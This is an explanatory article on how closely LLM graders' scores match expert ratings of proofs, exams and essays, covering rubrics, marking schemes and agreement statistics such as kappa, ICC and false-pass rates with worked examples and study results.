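# How closely LLM graders match expert ratings of technical work

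## How a language model and an expert score the same output

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a continuation of whatever text it receives. Researchers and companies also use these models to grade work. They give the model one output, such as a proof, a piece of code or a laboratory plan, with scoring instructions, and the model returns a score on a fixed scale. A model used this way is an *LLM grader*, though some researchers say "autograder" or "verifier". The wider practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

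An *expert rating* is the score that a qualified person in the field gives an output. To find out how good a grader is, researchers collect expert ratings for a set of outputs, run the grader on the same set, and compare the two sets of scores.

### One proof, two graders

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest for high-school students, fixes two positive whole numbers, k and d. Contestants had to prove that for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. For instance, if k = 2, d = 1 and n = 5, then nᵏ is 25 and the base is 10, so the digits are 2 and 5, which are both greater than 1.

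Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) print a partly correct solution to this problem, along with its score, in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* The solution sets a threshold for n of 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1). It then gives a formula for each digit, rearranges it into a fraction rounded down, and shows that the fraction is greater than d once n passes the threshold. These steps are correct, but they cover only the last k digits, and the writer never shows that nᵏ has no others. One line would prove this, since nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ, the smallest number with k + 1 digits in base 2n.

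An expert marks the solution against a list of steps, each worth a set number of points:

| Step | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for each digit of nᵏ in base 2n | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranging the formula so that it is easy to bound | 3 | 3 |
| Bounding it | 2 | 2 |
| A threshold that provably works, including a proof that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1 | 0 |

The total is 6 out of 7, with a short note that the point was lost for the missing line. The right score is unusually clear here because the example is a correct solution with that one line deliberately removed.

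The LLM grader gets the same material as text, in a single message called a prompt. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes its full prompt. The prompt assigns the model the role of an expert proof grader, describes the documents it will receive, and sets rules for scoring. For example, the model should credit an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it, and should give "conservative partial credit" for a step that is plausible but thinly argued. The rest of the prompt contains the problem, a correct solution, the list of steps with their points, and the proof to be graded. The model must return a whole number from 0 to 7, an assessment that explains how the points add up, and a list of specific errors. For the proof above, a grader that agreed with the expert would return a 6 and list the missing digit count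 as an error, while one that missed the gap would return a 7 and an empty list.

Prompts differ in whether the reason or the score comes first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a short template that puts a step-by-step analysis before the score, while Ma and colleagues put the score at the top of the reply. The order can matter because a language model generates text in order, so a reason written after the score cannot have influenced it. The order matters less for the many current models that reason separately before writing the reply. In either case, the written reason is also generated text, and it can help a person find a grader's mistake but is not a reliable record of how the model reached the score.

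Experts sometimes have machine help when they score. Ma and colleagues employed five experts with experience at the level of national olympiads or the Putnam, a hard undergraduate contest in North America, and let them choose to see an AI-generated judgment before they settled on a score. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, graded several hundred proofs without such help and then began to receive machine-written summaries. The organisers withheld the summaries in experiments that tested a model's own judgment, so that one model's opinion would not influence the human verdicts used to evaluate another. Experts also disagree with one another. Their ratings are the reference for comparison, but they can be wrong.

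### The scale, and what the grader has to go on

A scale such as 0 to 7 is an *ordinal scale*, meaning that its steps have an order but need not be equal in size. The grading benchmark in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses the grades "incorrect", "partial", "almost" and "correct", and nobody could say whether the distance from "partial" to "almost" equals the distance from "almost" to "correct". Numerical scores have the same problem. Ma and colleagues observe that scores on the 0–7 scale fall into four bands: 0 for an incorrect proof, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for a nearly complete proof, and 7 for a fully correct one. Going from 3 to 4 therefore changes the verdict from partial progress to nearly complete, while going from 4 to 5 leaves it the same. The steps are even more uneven in one set of instructions that Ospanov and colleagues reprint. Its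 general guidelines define only the scores 7, 6, 1 and 0, with nothing between "almost correct" at 6 and "partial progress" at 1.

Some rubrics require graders to treat every step between scores as equal. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses one such rubric, which scores essays from 1 to 6, in a study from the research institute RAND that compares several ways of prompting a grader. People's judgments may not follow this instruction, but anyone who averages the gaps between two sets of scores assumes that they do.

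A *rubric* is a set of written criteria for each score. It can be general enough to apply to any proof. Under the general rubric of Ma and colleagues, a largely correct proof with only minor issues, such as a small calculation mistake, gets a 5 or a 6, and a proof with some key ideas but also significant errors or missing steps gets a 3 or a 4. The olympiad proof could get a 5 or a 6 under this rubric, depending on how the grader weighs the missing line.

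A *marking scheme* is a rubric for one problem that lists the points each step earns or loses. The table above is a simple one. Ma and colleagues show a fuller example for another problem from the same olympiad, about the roots of a polynomial. It has four checkpoints, worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points. It also caps the score at 5 for a proof with a flaw in its central lemma, and at 3 for a proof that stops after the second checkpoint. It gives no points for, among other things, stating a theorem without using it or checking only specific examples. Outside mathematics, a marking scheme may be a plain checklist. Each biology question in the RAND study has a list of 1 to 22 items that the answer should contain, each worth one point, with no half points.

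Marking schemes can also be faulty. Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write theirs from the official solutions, and their experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. One complaint during development was that draft schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma.

A *reference solution* is a correct answer that the grader receives for comparison. For the olympiad problem, it is a complete proof, including the line about the number of digits, so a grader that compares an answer with it has a fair chance of noticing what is missing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends references particularly for factual questions on which the model's own knowledge may be unreliable. Ospanov and colleagues test a "Full" setting, in which the model has both the reference solution and the marking scheme, and a "Blind" setting, in which it has only the problem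 and the answer and must work out what a complete answer would contain.

### Scoring singly and choosing between two

The grader described here scores one output at a time, which researchers call *pointwise* scoring. Much of the research on LLM judges instead uses *pairwise* comparison, in which the model is given two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This does not require a fixed standard for what a score such as 6 means. *SCAN* (2025), which describes a method for assessing language models, cites earlier studies in which pairwise comparison was typically more reliable than pointwise scoring.

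Pairwise comparison takes more work than pointwise scoring because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Ranking 16 proofs by comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, while pointwise scoring takes 16 readings. Dev and colleagues point out that there is often no second answer to compare with. A comparison also gives only an order, so one of two failed proofs will still win, even if it deserves a score of only 1. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models grade human solutions, makes the same distinction and places rubric-based grading, educational feedback and the scoring of outputs for use in training on the pointwise side, since all of them need an absolute judgment. Only pointwise scoring can show whether a model gives a proof the same 6 as an expert, so the pairwise research can do little to answer that question.

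### Why technical answers are hard to mark

A proof with one bad line may be worth nothing, while an essay with one bad paragraph can still be mostly good. The olympiad solution lost only a point because the missing line was true and easy to supply, but other lines matter more. The proof uses the condition that n is odd only once, to ensure that a certain remainder is not zero. For even n the claim is false. When k = 2, for example, n² always ends in 0 in base 2n (4² is 16, which is 20 in base 8). So a proof that never used the condition would be wrong, even if every other line looked just as good. Ospanov and colleagues describe the grader's job as finding the point of failure and then working out its effect on the final grade. When they planted errors in proofs for their tests, they took off more for gaps in fundamental steps, because such a gap usually loses points later in the grading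 scheme too.

A second difficulty is that a good answer may not resemble the reference solution. In the polynomial problem, a student can prove the central lemma with Rolle's theorem, which concerns the derivative of a function between its roots, or with Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of roots by counting sign changes. Either proof earns the same two points under the scheme, but a scheme cannot list methods that nobody thought of. Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. The grader prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, includes a similar instruction to match the steps of a different but valid method to equivalent checkpoints. Under the same prompt, the model must also follow the marking scheme when it assigns points, and it has to decide how to reconcile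 the two instructions.

Unfinished answers make this worse. If a student takes an unusual approach and stops halfway, fair partial credit depends on how much work was left. *RefGrader* (2025), a study of automated proof grading, argues that a model that cannot finish the problem using that approach has no clear basis for the score, even if it can solve the problem another way.

Some checks also need knowledge that the output doesn't contain. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests models on research-level mathematics, several people graded some of the same answers. In some disagreements, the second grader marked an answer wrong because they did not know that a result it cited exists and applies. A grader could also make the opposite mistake and accept a theorem that does not exist because it sounds right. In biology the problem is more basic, because even careful reading cannot establish whether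 a laboratory step would work.

The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* could decline to grade a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted to follow, and they could flag a verdict as uncertain. The grader prompts of Ma and colleagues require the model to return a whole number between 0 and 7 for every proof, with no option to decline or to flag uncertainty.

### Why anyone uses LLM graders

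Expert grading is slow and expensive, and few people are qualified to do it. Ma and colleagues needed human scores for 464 proofs for a single experiment, in which a model wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and graders tried to pick the best. Developers who want to train a model on the quality of its proofs need a score for every attempt, which is more than any team of mathematicians could grade.

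Dev and colleagues compared the time and cost of model and human grading in an April 2026 report. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded 48 biology answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16, or a third of a cent per answer. Three people without specialist training each took about four hours to grade the same answers. At $60 an hour, that comes to $240 per person, or $5 per answer.

The model's cost reflects July 2025 prices. More importantly, the calculation compares the model with three research assistants who had at most introductory college biology, not with experts. It leaves out the time of the three biologists with doctorates who provided the reference scores. Without those scores, nobody could have known whether the $0.16 bought accurate grading, and a team starting in a new field has to pay for some expert scores before it can trust the grader.

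Whether a language model's cheaper score is worth using depends on how closely it matches the expert's. The two scores can be compared by how often they agree, either exactly or to within a point. The direction of the errors matters too. A 7 for the olympiad proof is too generous and a 4 is too harsh, and over many proofs such errors can cancel out in the average while individual scores remain badly off. It also matters which outputs the model misjudges. It might score perfect and hopeless answers well but partly correct ones badly, and those are the answers for which an eight-step scale is supposed to be more useful than pass or fail.

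## Exact, within-one and chance-corrected agreement

Researchers use half a dozen common statistics to compare a grader's scores with an expert's, and the same grader can look good on some and poor on others. The table gives an invented example in which an expert and an LLM grader each scored the same 100 outputs from 1 to 5. Each cell counts the outputs that received a given pair of scores.

| Expert's score | Grader gives 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
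|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 6 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 24 | 36 | 21 | 100 |

Outputs on the diagonal from top left to bottom right got the same score from the grader and the expert. The grader gave a higher score than the expert to the 38 outputs above the diagonal, which are over-credits, and a lower score to the 10 below it.

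### Matches and gaps

The expert's score for an output is *e*, the grader's score is *g*, and the number of outputs is *n*. Four of the statistics require only counting and addition.

| Statistic | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | outputs with *g* = *e*, divided by *n* | (7 + 6 + 11 + 16 + 12) / 100 = 52% |
| Within-one agreement | outputs on which *g* and *e* differ by at most 1, divided by *n* | (52 + 41) / 100 = 93% |
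| Mean absolute error | sum of the gaps between *g* and *e*, ignoring their direction, divided by *n* | (41 × 1 + 7 × 2) / 100 = 0.55 |
| Mean signed error | sum of *g* − *e*, divided by *n* | (31 × 1 + 7 × 2 − 10 × 1) / 100 = +0.35 |

Papers use different names for these measures. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls within-one agreement "adjacent agreement", and many papers call the mean signed error "bias".

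Mean signed error can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because positive and negative errors cancel out. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, ran Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on school essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. With a detailed rubric, the model's mean signed error was only −0.05, but it matched the human score exactly on 47% of the essays and was off by 0.60 points on average. On a second set of essays, its content scores had a mean signed error of +0.02 but matched the human scores exactly on only 12%. The second scale ran from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, which made exact matches harder, but the average error was also larger, at 0.72 points.

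Chance also affects these figures when the sample is small. With 100 outputs, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points for the invented grader's exact agreement and about ±0.15 for its mean signed error. The mean signed error of +0.35 is therefore reliably above zero and counts as an optimism bias.

### What within-one agreement hides

A grader that rated every output 3 would be within one point of the expert on 75 of the 100 outputs (the twenty the expert rated 2, the thirty rated 3 and the twenty-five rated 4). The real grader's 93% is only 18 percentage points higher. The constant grader's mean signed error, −0.15, is even better than the real grader's, but its weakness shows in its exact agreement of 30% and mean absolute error of 0.95.

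In one of their prompts, Xiong and colleagues told a model to reason step by step before scoring student writing from 0 to 4. The model gave 59% of the responses the middle score of 2, while human scorers gave that score to 20%. Exact agreement was between 38% and 45% in the three school grades tested, but within-one agreement was about 78% in all three.

Within-one agreement also depends on the length of the scale. If two people each picked a score at random, with every score equally likely, they would land within one point of each other 52% of the time on a 1–5 scale, 34% on the 0–7 scale used for olympiad proofs, and 3% on a 0–100 scale. Within-one figures from different scales therefore can't be compared directly.

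The trouble is worst when somebody uses the scores to pass or fail outputs. Suppose the pass mark in the example is 4. The expert fails 60 outputs, and the grader passes 20 of them: three that the expert scored 2 and seventeen that the expert scored 3. The *false-pass rate*, which some papers call the leniency rate, is

outputs that the expert fails and the grader passes / outputs that the expert fails = 20 / 60 = 33%.

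The expert gave 14 of those 20 outputs a 3 and the grader gave them a 4, so within-one agreement counts them as matches. The grader fails only 3 of the 40 outputs that the expert passes.

In the example, the grader passes a third of the outputs that should fail, and 20 of its 57 passes (35%) are wrong. The share of passes that are wrong depends on how many outputs deserve to pass. If only 10 in 100 did, as may happen on very hard problems, a grader with the same two error rates would pass about 9 of those 10 and 30 of the other 90, so about three-quarters of its passes would be wrong.

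### Subtracting what chance would produce

Some agreement is luck. If someone shuffled the grader's 100 scores and dealt them out again at random, some would still match the expert's. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far a grader gets beyond that point:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement is the expert's share of each score multiplied by the grader's share of the same score, summed over all scores. In the example this is 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.15 × 0.21 = 0.2225. Kappa is then (0.52 − 0.2225) / (1 − 0.2225), or 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

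Plain kappa gives no credit for near misses, so a 3 that should have been a 4 costs as much as a 1 that should have been a 5. *Quadratic weighted kappa* penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points costs four times as much as a gap of one. Its formula is

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance).

In the example, 52 outputs have no gap, 41 have a gap of one and 7 have a gap of two, so the observed part, which is the average squared gap, is (41 × 1 + 7 × 4) / 100 = 0.69.

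The disagreement expected by chance for each expert score is the average squared gap between that score and a score drawn at random from the grader's column totals. For an expert score of 3, the squared gaps to grader scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The grader gives those scores in 9%, 10%, 24%, 36% and 21% of cases, so the average is 0.36 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.36 + 0.84 = 1.66. The other rows work the same way.

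| Expert's score | Share of outputs | Average squared gap to a random grader score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 7.66 | 0.766 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3.66 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.66 | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.66 | 0.415 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 3.66 | 0.549 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 2.960 |

The result is 1 − 0.69 / 2.96, or about 0.77. The constant grader gets exactly 0, because shuffling a column of 3s leaves it unchanged.

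Whether 0.77 is good depends on the convention. Xiong and colleagues cite a rule from automated essay scoring that treats values above 0.70 as acceptable and values above 0.80 as strong. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses another common set of labels, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are risky to apply without knowing which kappa a paper used. With linear weights, where the penalty grows in proportion to the gap instead of its square, the example's kappa is 0.60. The same scores from the invented grader are therefore below "moderate" on plain kappa (0.38), "moderate" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic ones.

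Critics have long regarded the choice of weights in weighted kappa as arbitrary, and some advise against using it altogether (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021, *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*). Weighting disagreements by the squared gap between scores also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal.

*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* proves that, on a scale with an odd number of steps, exact agreement on the middle score can have no effect on quadratic weighted kappa. This happens when one scorer uses the scale symmetrically, with as many 1s as 5s and as many 2s as 4s. The invented expert's scores are nearly symmetrical, so adding another 100 outputs that both scorers give a 3 would raise exact agreement from 52% to 76%, but quadratic weighted kappa would still round to 0.77.

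### The mix of outputs changes the result

Kappa depends on which outputs are compared as well as on the grader. On the 55 outputs in the example that the expert scored 3 or 4, the grader does about as well as on the full set, with 49% exact agreement, 95% within one, and a mean absolute error of 0.56. But quadratic weighted kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.28. Without the very good and very bad outputs, a random score would not be far off either, so the grader has less room to improve on chance.

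For this reason some researchers distrust kappa when most outputs have similar scores. *Exposía* (2026), a collection of research proposals and peer feedback, therefore reports raw quadratic weighted agreement, which keeps the squared penalties but drops the correction for chance. This avoids kappa's problem with similar scores, but it again gives a high score to a grader that always answers 3. With the usual weights, which divide each squared gap by the largest possible squared gap, that grader gets 0.91 and the invented grader gets 0.96.

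Raw agreement can also mislead when judgments are yes-or-no. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates between model judges and experts of 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. But if experts accept 83% of outputs, a judge that accepts every output also reaches 0.83 without evaluating any of them. Reports of raw agreement should therefore include the distribution of expert ratings, and preferably the full table of score pairs, from which readers can calculate the other agreement measures.

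### When every score is too high

A *correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The most common one, Pearson's, divides the covariance of the two sets (how much they vary together) by the product of their standard deviations (how much each varies). If a grader adds exactly one point to every expert score, the correlation is a perfect 1, though no scores match. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) points out that correlations can be high even when scores rarely match.

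Kappa does penalise a constant shift, but often only lightly. For a reasonably large set of outputs, a formula that de Raadt and colleagues give comes down to

quadratic weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (expert's variance + grader's variance + squared difference between the two means).

In the example, this is 2 × 1.135 / (1.4275 + 1.41 + 0.1225), which is again 0.77. The optimism bias enters only through the last term, 0.35 squared, which is about 0.12, while the two variances add up to 2.84. Without that term the result would be 0.80, so the bias lowers it by only 0.03, even though it moves a third of the failing outputs over the pass mark.

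For a more extreme case, suppose experts give a set of proofs scores spread evenly from 0 to 6, and a grader gives every proof one point more. Exact agreement is 0%, but within-one agreement is 100%, the correlation is 1, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.89, which is "strong" under the essay-scoring convention. The grader has still given a 7 to every proof that experts scored 6 because something was missing.

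Whether this matters depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about ratings of photographs. Raters only need to agree on the order to pick out the highest-rated faces, but they must also agree on the level for a fixed cut-off score to make sense. The same holds for proofs. A developer who wants the best of 16 attempts at a problem can use a grader that adds a point to every score, but an examiner who uses it with a pass mark could pass proofs that experts would fail.

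### What the intraclass correlation adds

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) separates the grader's consistent generosity from its other errors. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the particular output, a bias that belongs to the scorer, and noise. Two versions of the coefficient follow:

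absolute-agreement ICC = variance in quality / (variance in quality + variance in bias + noise variance)

consistency ICC = variance in quality / (variance in quality + noise variance)

The consistency ICC leaves out the scorer's bias, so if it is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, one scorer is systematically more generous. For the proofs with one point added to each score, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is about 0.9.

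In the 100-output example the two values are 0.80 and 0.77, a gap few readers would worry about. Liljequist and colleagues also recommend an F-test, which compares the variation between the scorers' averages with the noise. The ratio should be around 1 without bias and is about 21 here, so there is certainly bias, even though both coefficients look good. For a single grader and a single expert, the absolute-agreement ICC nearly equals quadratic weighted kappa, so reporting it alone adds little. It is more useful when there are several scorers or scores can be fractions.

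Both coefficients are also higher when quality varies more across the sample, because both mainly measure whether the scorers can tell outputs apart. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* calls this "reliability" and uses "agreement" for how close the scores are to identical.

*A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* found that quadratic weighted kappa and four kinds of correlation usually led to the same conclusion on its data. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* calculated 20 coefficients on each of four data sets and got very different values. These results are compatible, because de Raadt and colleagues show that quadratic weighted kappa, Pearson's correlation and the ICC stay close when the two scorers have similar averages and similar spreads. An LLM grader with an optimism bias has a different average from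 the expert, so this finding doesn't cover the case that matters most here. The mean signed error and the false-pass rate show the bias directly and should be reported with any coefficient.

### Does the choice of scale matter?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the absolute-agreement ICC to test whether people and models agree better on some scales than on others. It used 150 items, 25 from each of six public test sets. The tasks were to rate how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is, how sound a moral choice is, how truthful a short answer is, how good a chatbot's reply is, and how good a news summary is.

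Twelve graduate students scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could use fractions, and sessions with the same items were about a week or more apart to make the students less likely to remember their earlier scores. Six models did the same: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Mistral 7B. The study, published in January 2026, mainly compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

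| Scale | ICC between students and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 1.2 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 11.5 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but its lead over 0–100 was only 0.013. When Li and colleagues reran two of the models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, a much larger difference than the one between the two scales. The evidence against 0–10 is a little stronger, since agreement was lowest on that scale for five of the six models. The best scale also varied by task. Students and models agreed most on 0–5 for four of the tasks, on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chatbot replies.

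The task made far more difference than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC ranged from 0.91 for sentence similarity to 0.52 for chatbot replies. Yet the chatbot replies also had the smallest average gap of the six tasks, at 8.5% of the scale. Their ICC was probably low for the same reason that kappa fell to 0.28 in the invented example. If most replies are of similar quality, even small errors are large compared with the differences between them.

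Little of this applies directly to technical work. The raters were students, not experts in the subject, none of the six tasks involved a proof, code or a laboratory plan, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The task most like checking a technical claim was judging whether a short answer is true, and its ICC on the 0–5 scale was only 0.57. Because the study allowed fractional scores, it also doesn't show how many levels a scale should have. A marking scheme assigns points to particular steps of the solution, so a team could not move from 0–7 to 0–5 without rewriting the scheme.

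A model's scores on different scales are not interchangeable, so halving its score out of 10 does not reliably give the score it would have given out of 5. When each model scored the chatbot replies on all three scales, the ICC between its own sets of scores averaged 0.74, and for Mistral it was 0.48.

### Experts' agreement with one another

A grader's rate of exact agreement with an expert can't be judged without knowing how often a second expert agrees with the first on the same outputs. A grader that matches the expert on 52% of outputs would be almost as close as a second expert who matches on 55%, but far behind one who matches on 85%.

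To measure how closely experts agree with each other, researchers have two or more experts independently score the same outputs, using the same rubric and reference solution, and calculate for each pair the same statistic they report for the LLM grader. Testing organisations have long used agreement between human raters in this way to evaluate automated scores. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists the change from human–human to human–machine kappa among the most widely used statistics.

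A grader can agree with an expert more closely than two experts agree with each other, so expert–expert agreement is not a strict ceiling, although it is often called one. Suppose each expert's score is the true quality of the output plus some random error, and two such experts correlate at 0.64. A perfect grader, which always returned the true quality, would correlate with either expert at the square root of 0.64, which is 0.80, because only one person's errors would lower the correlation. Even a perfect grader therefore cannot reach 1 against a single expert, and a grader that exceeds the expert–expert figure has not necessarily beaten the experts.

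Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit because their individual errors partly cancel. The twelve students in the grading-scale study had a panel reliability of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale. If that figure describes their average score, as the design suggests, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.65 for a single student. An LLM grader will therefore look better when compared with a panel's average than with one person, so comparing it with the panel while comparing the experts only with each other gives it an unfair advantage.

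A human-agreement ceiling based on only a few outputs or experts can also mislead. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners scored the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam on a 0–10 scale. The weighted kappas for the three pairs of examiners were 0.38, 0.29 and 0.75. One examiner accounted for both low values, and much of the disagreement came from three answers on a point that the marking rules did not settle. On the other 12 answers, the examiners agreed with one another nearly as well as three LLMs did. Using the average kappa, 0.47, as the human ceiling would have set a very low standard for any model.

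The LLMs in that study agreed with one another more than the examiners did, with an average kappa of 0.71. This doesn't make them better examiners, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, which still counts as agreement. Shared mistakes can also make experts seem more reliable than they are, for example when they all follow the same faulty marking scheme or read the same machine-written summary first.

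### When the expert is wrong

All of these statistics treat the expert rating as correct. Kucia and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one reference score per output, their essay data cannot separate the model's errors from legitimate disagreement. If an expert overlooks a gap in a proof and gives it full marks, a grader that deducts marks for the gap will appear too harsh.

Reviewing only the cases in which grader and expert disagree favours the grader. Suppose that in the 100-output example a second expert reviews the 20 outputs that the grader passed and the first expert failed, and decides that 5 should have passed. The experts now fail 55 outputs and the grader passes 15 of those, so the false-pass rate drops from 33% to 27%. But nobody has reviewed the 37 outputs that both passed. If 4 of them contain an error that both the grader and the first expert missed, the experts should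 fail 59 outputs, of which the grader passes 19, and the false-pass rate is 32%.

A fair check therefore includes a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, and the reviewer should not know which score came from the model. This takes more expert time, but errors shared by the model and the original rater appear only among the agreements.

Scorers sometimes disagree because the criteria are unclear. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* reports kappas of 0.31 to 0.52 between several models and a human on one set of studies, using the original version of a checklist. With a revised version, on three sets, kappas ranged from 0.41 to 0.72, and GPT-5 mini was closest to the human. Bad wording in the original checklist probably caused some of the apparent grader error.

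## Agreement rates measured in different technical fields

Researchers have compared LLM graders with experts on chemistry exams, finance essays, medical advice, attempts to replicate research papers and several other kinds of work. Exact agreement ranged from 42% on a five-step scale to 83% on pass-or-fail judgments, so the different scales may explain much of the gap. In most of the studies that measured the direction of the error, the LLM graded more strictly than the experts.

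It also matters who wrote the work, since a language model may judge text like its own differently from a student's.

### Work by students and teachers

The largest set of scores comes from a handwritten final exam in general chemistry at ETH Zurich. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini images of each exam page and the matching page of the marking scheme. The model scored 13,616 problem parts from 296 students. Teaching assistants had scored the same work for the real exam. One assistant handled each part, marking about the first twenty answers with the instructor and the rest alone.

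The model gave exactly the assistant's score on 64% of the parts, a lower score on 24% and a higher score on 14% (figures are rounded). One step on this scale is usually a quarter of a point. The model was more than one step too low on 15% of the parts, so it was within one step of the assistant's score on between 73% and 85% of them. On average it gave 0.08 points less per part than the assistants, which adds up to about 3.7 points out of 60 for each student over the exam's 46 parts.

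Exact agreement depended heavily on the type of question. It was 80% on the one long written answer, 74% on short answers, 65% on calculations, 56% on the drawing question and 33% on the question that had students draw lines on a graph. In one electron diagram, the model misread the energy axis arrow as an extra electron and gave a correct answer no points. Some of the disagreement therefore came from misreading the page, and it might shrink if students typed their answers.

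Another part of the gap came from the assistants, who often gave partial credit for a serious attempt with a wrong result and usually gave full credit when a student applied the right method to a wrong number from an earlier step. The marking scheme did not spell out all such cases. In one case, the model was probably right and the assistant wrong. A student had written Ti (titanium) where the answer was Tl (thallium), and the assistant gave full credit, apparently after misreading the handwriting.

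Gray and Fragoso-Diaz (2026), in *Adoption of Large Language Model for Improving Grading Timing*, compared ChatGPT's scores with instructors' scores on 69 student papers from an engineering economics course. The papers were about ethical problems at work, such as nepotism and harassment. Two instructors scored each paper independently from 0 to 4 and then agreed on one score. ChatGPT, using the 5.2 model, was given the assignment, the rubric and example papers written to illustrate each score. Gray and Fragoso-Diaz had predicted a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 but found 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.128. Quadratic weighting raised kappa only to 0.25.

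Their full table of score pairs makes it possible to see what went wrong.

| Instructors' score | Grader gives 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The LLM grader and the instructors gave the same score to 29 papers (42%) and were within a point on 54 (78%). The grader scored 38 papers lower than the instructors did and 2 higher, with a mean signed error of −0.71. Most of the disagreement was over papers the instructors thought excellent, where the grader gave a 3 or a 2 to 24 of 30. The rubric separates a 4 from a 3 mainly by asking for a "comprehensive" instead of a "good" understanding, and those words don't specify how much understanding a 4 requires.

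The instructors also gave 63 of the 69 papers a 3 or a 4, so a grader that gave every paper a 3 would have matched them on 48% of the papers and come within a point on 99%, beating ChatGPT on both measures. That grader's kappa would have been 0, however, so ChatGPT's scores did contain some information about which papers were better, even though they were at the wrong level.

The highest rate of agreement within one point on human writing comes from *Using Generative AI to Enhance Community Support for Alternative Grading Practices* (Menon, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Google's Gemini scored five sections in each of 30 short guides in which computing teachers describe ways of grading students. It rated how clear and usable each section was from 0 to 5, with half points allowed, and its scores were compared with those of one person, the project's maintainer. The team rewrote the prompt seven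 times, each time reviewing the scores that differed from the maintainer's by more than a point. Agreement within one point rose from 111 of the 150 section scores (74%) to 128 (85.3%). The final grader's scores were still 0.37 points higher than the maintainer's on average.

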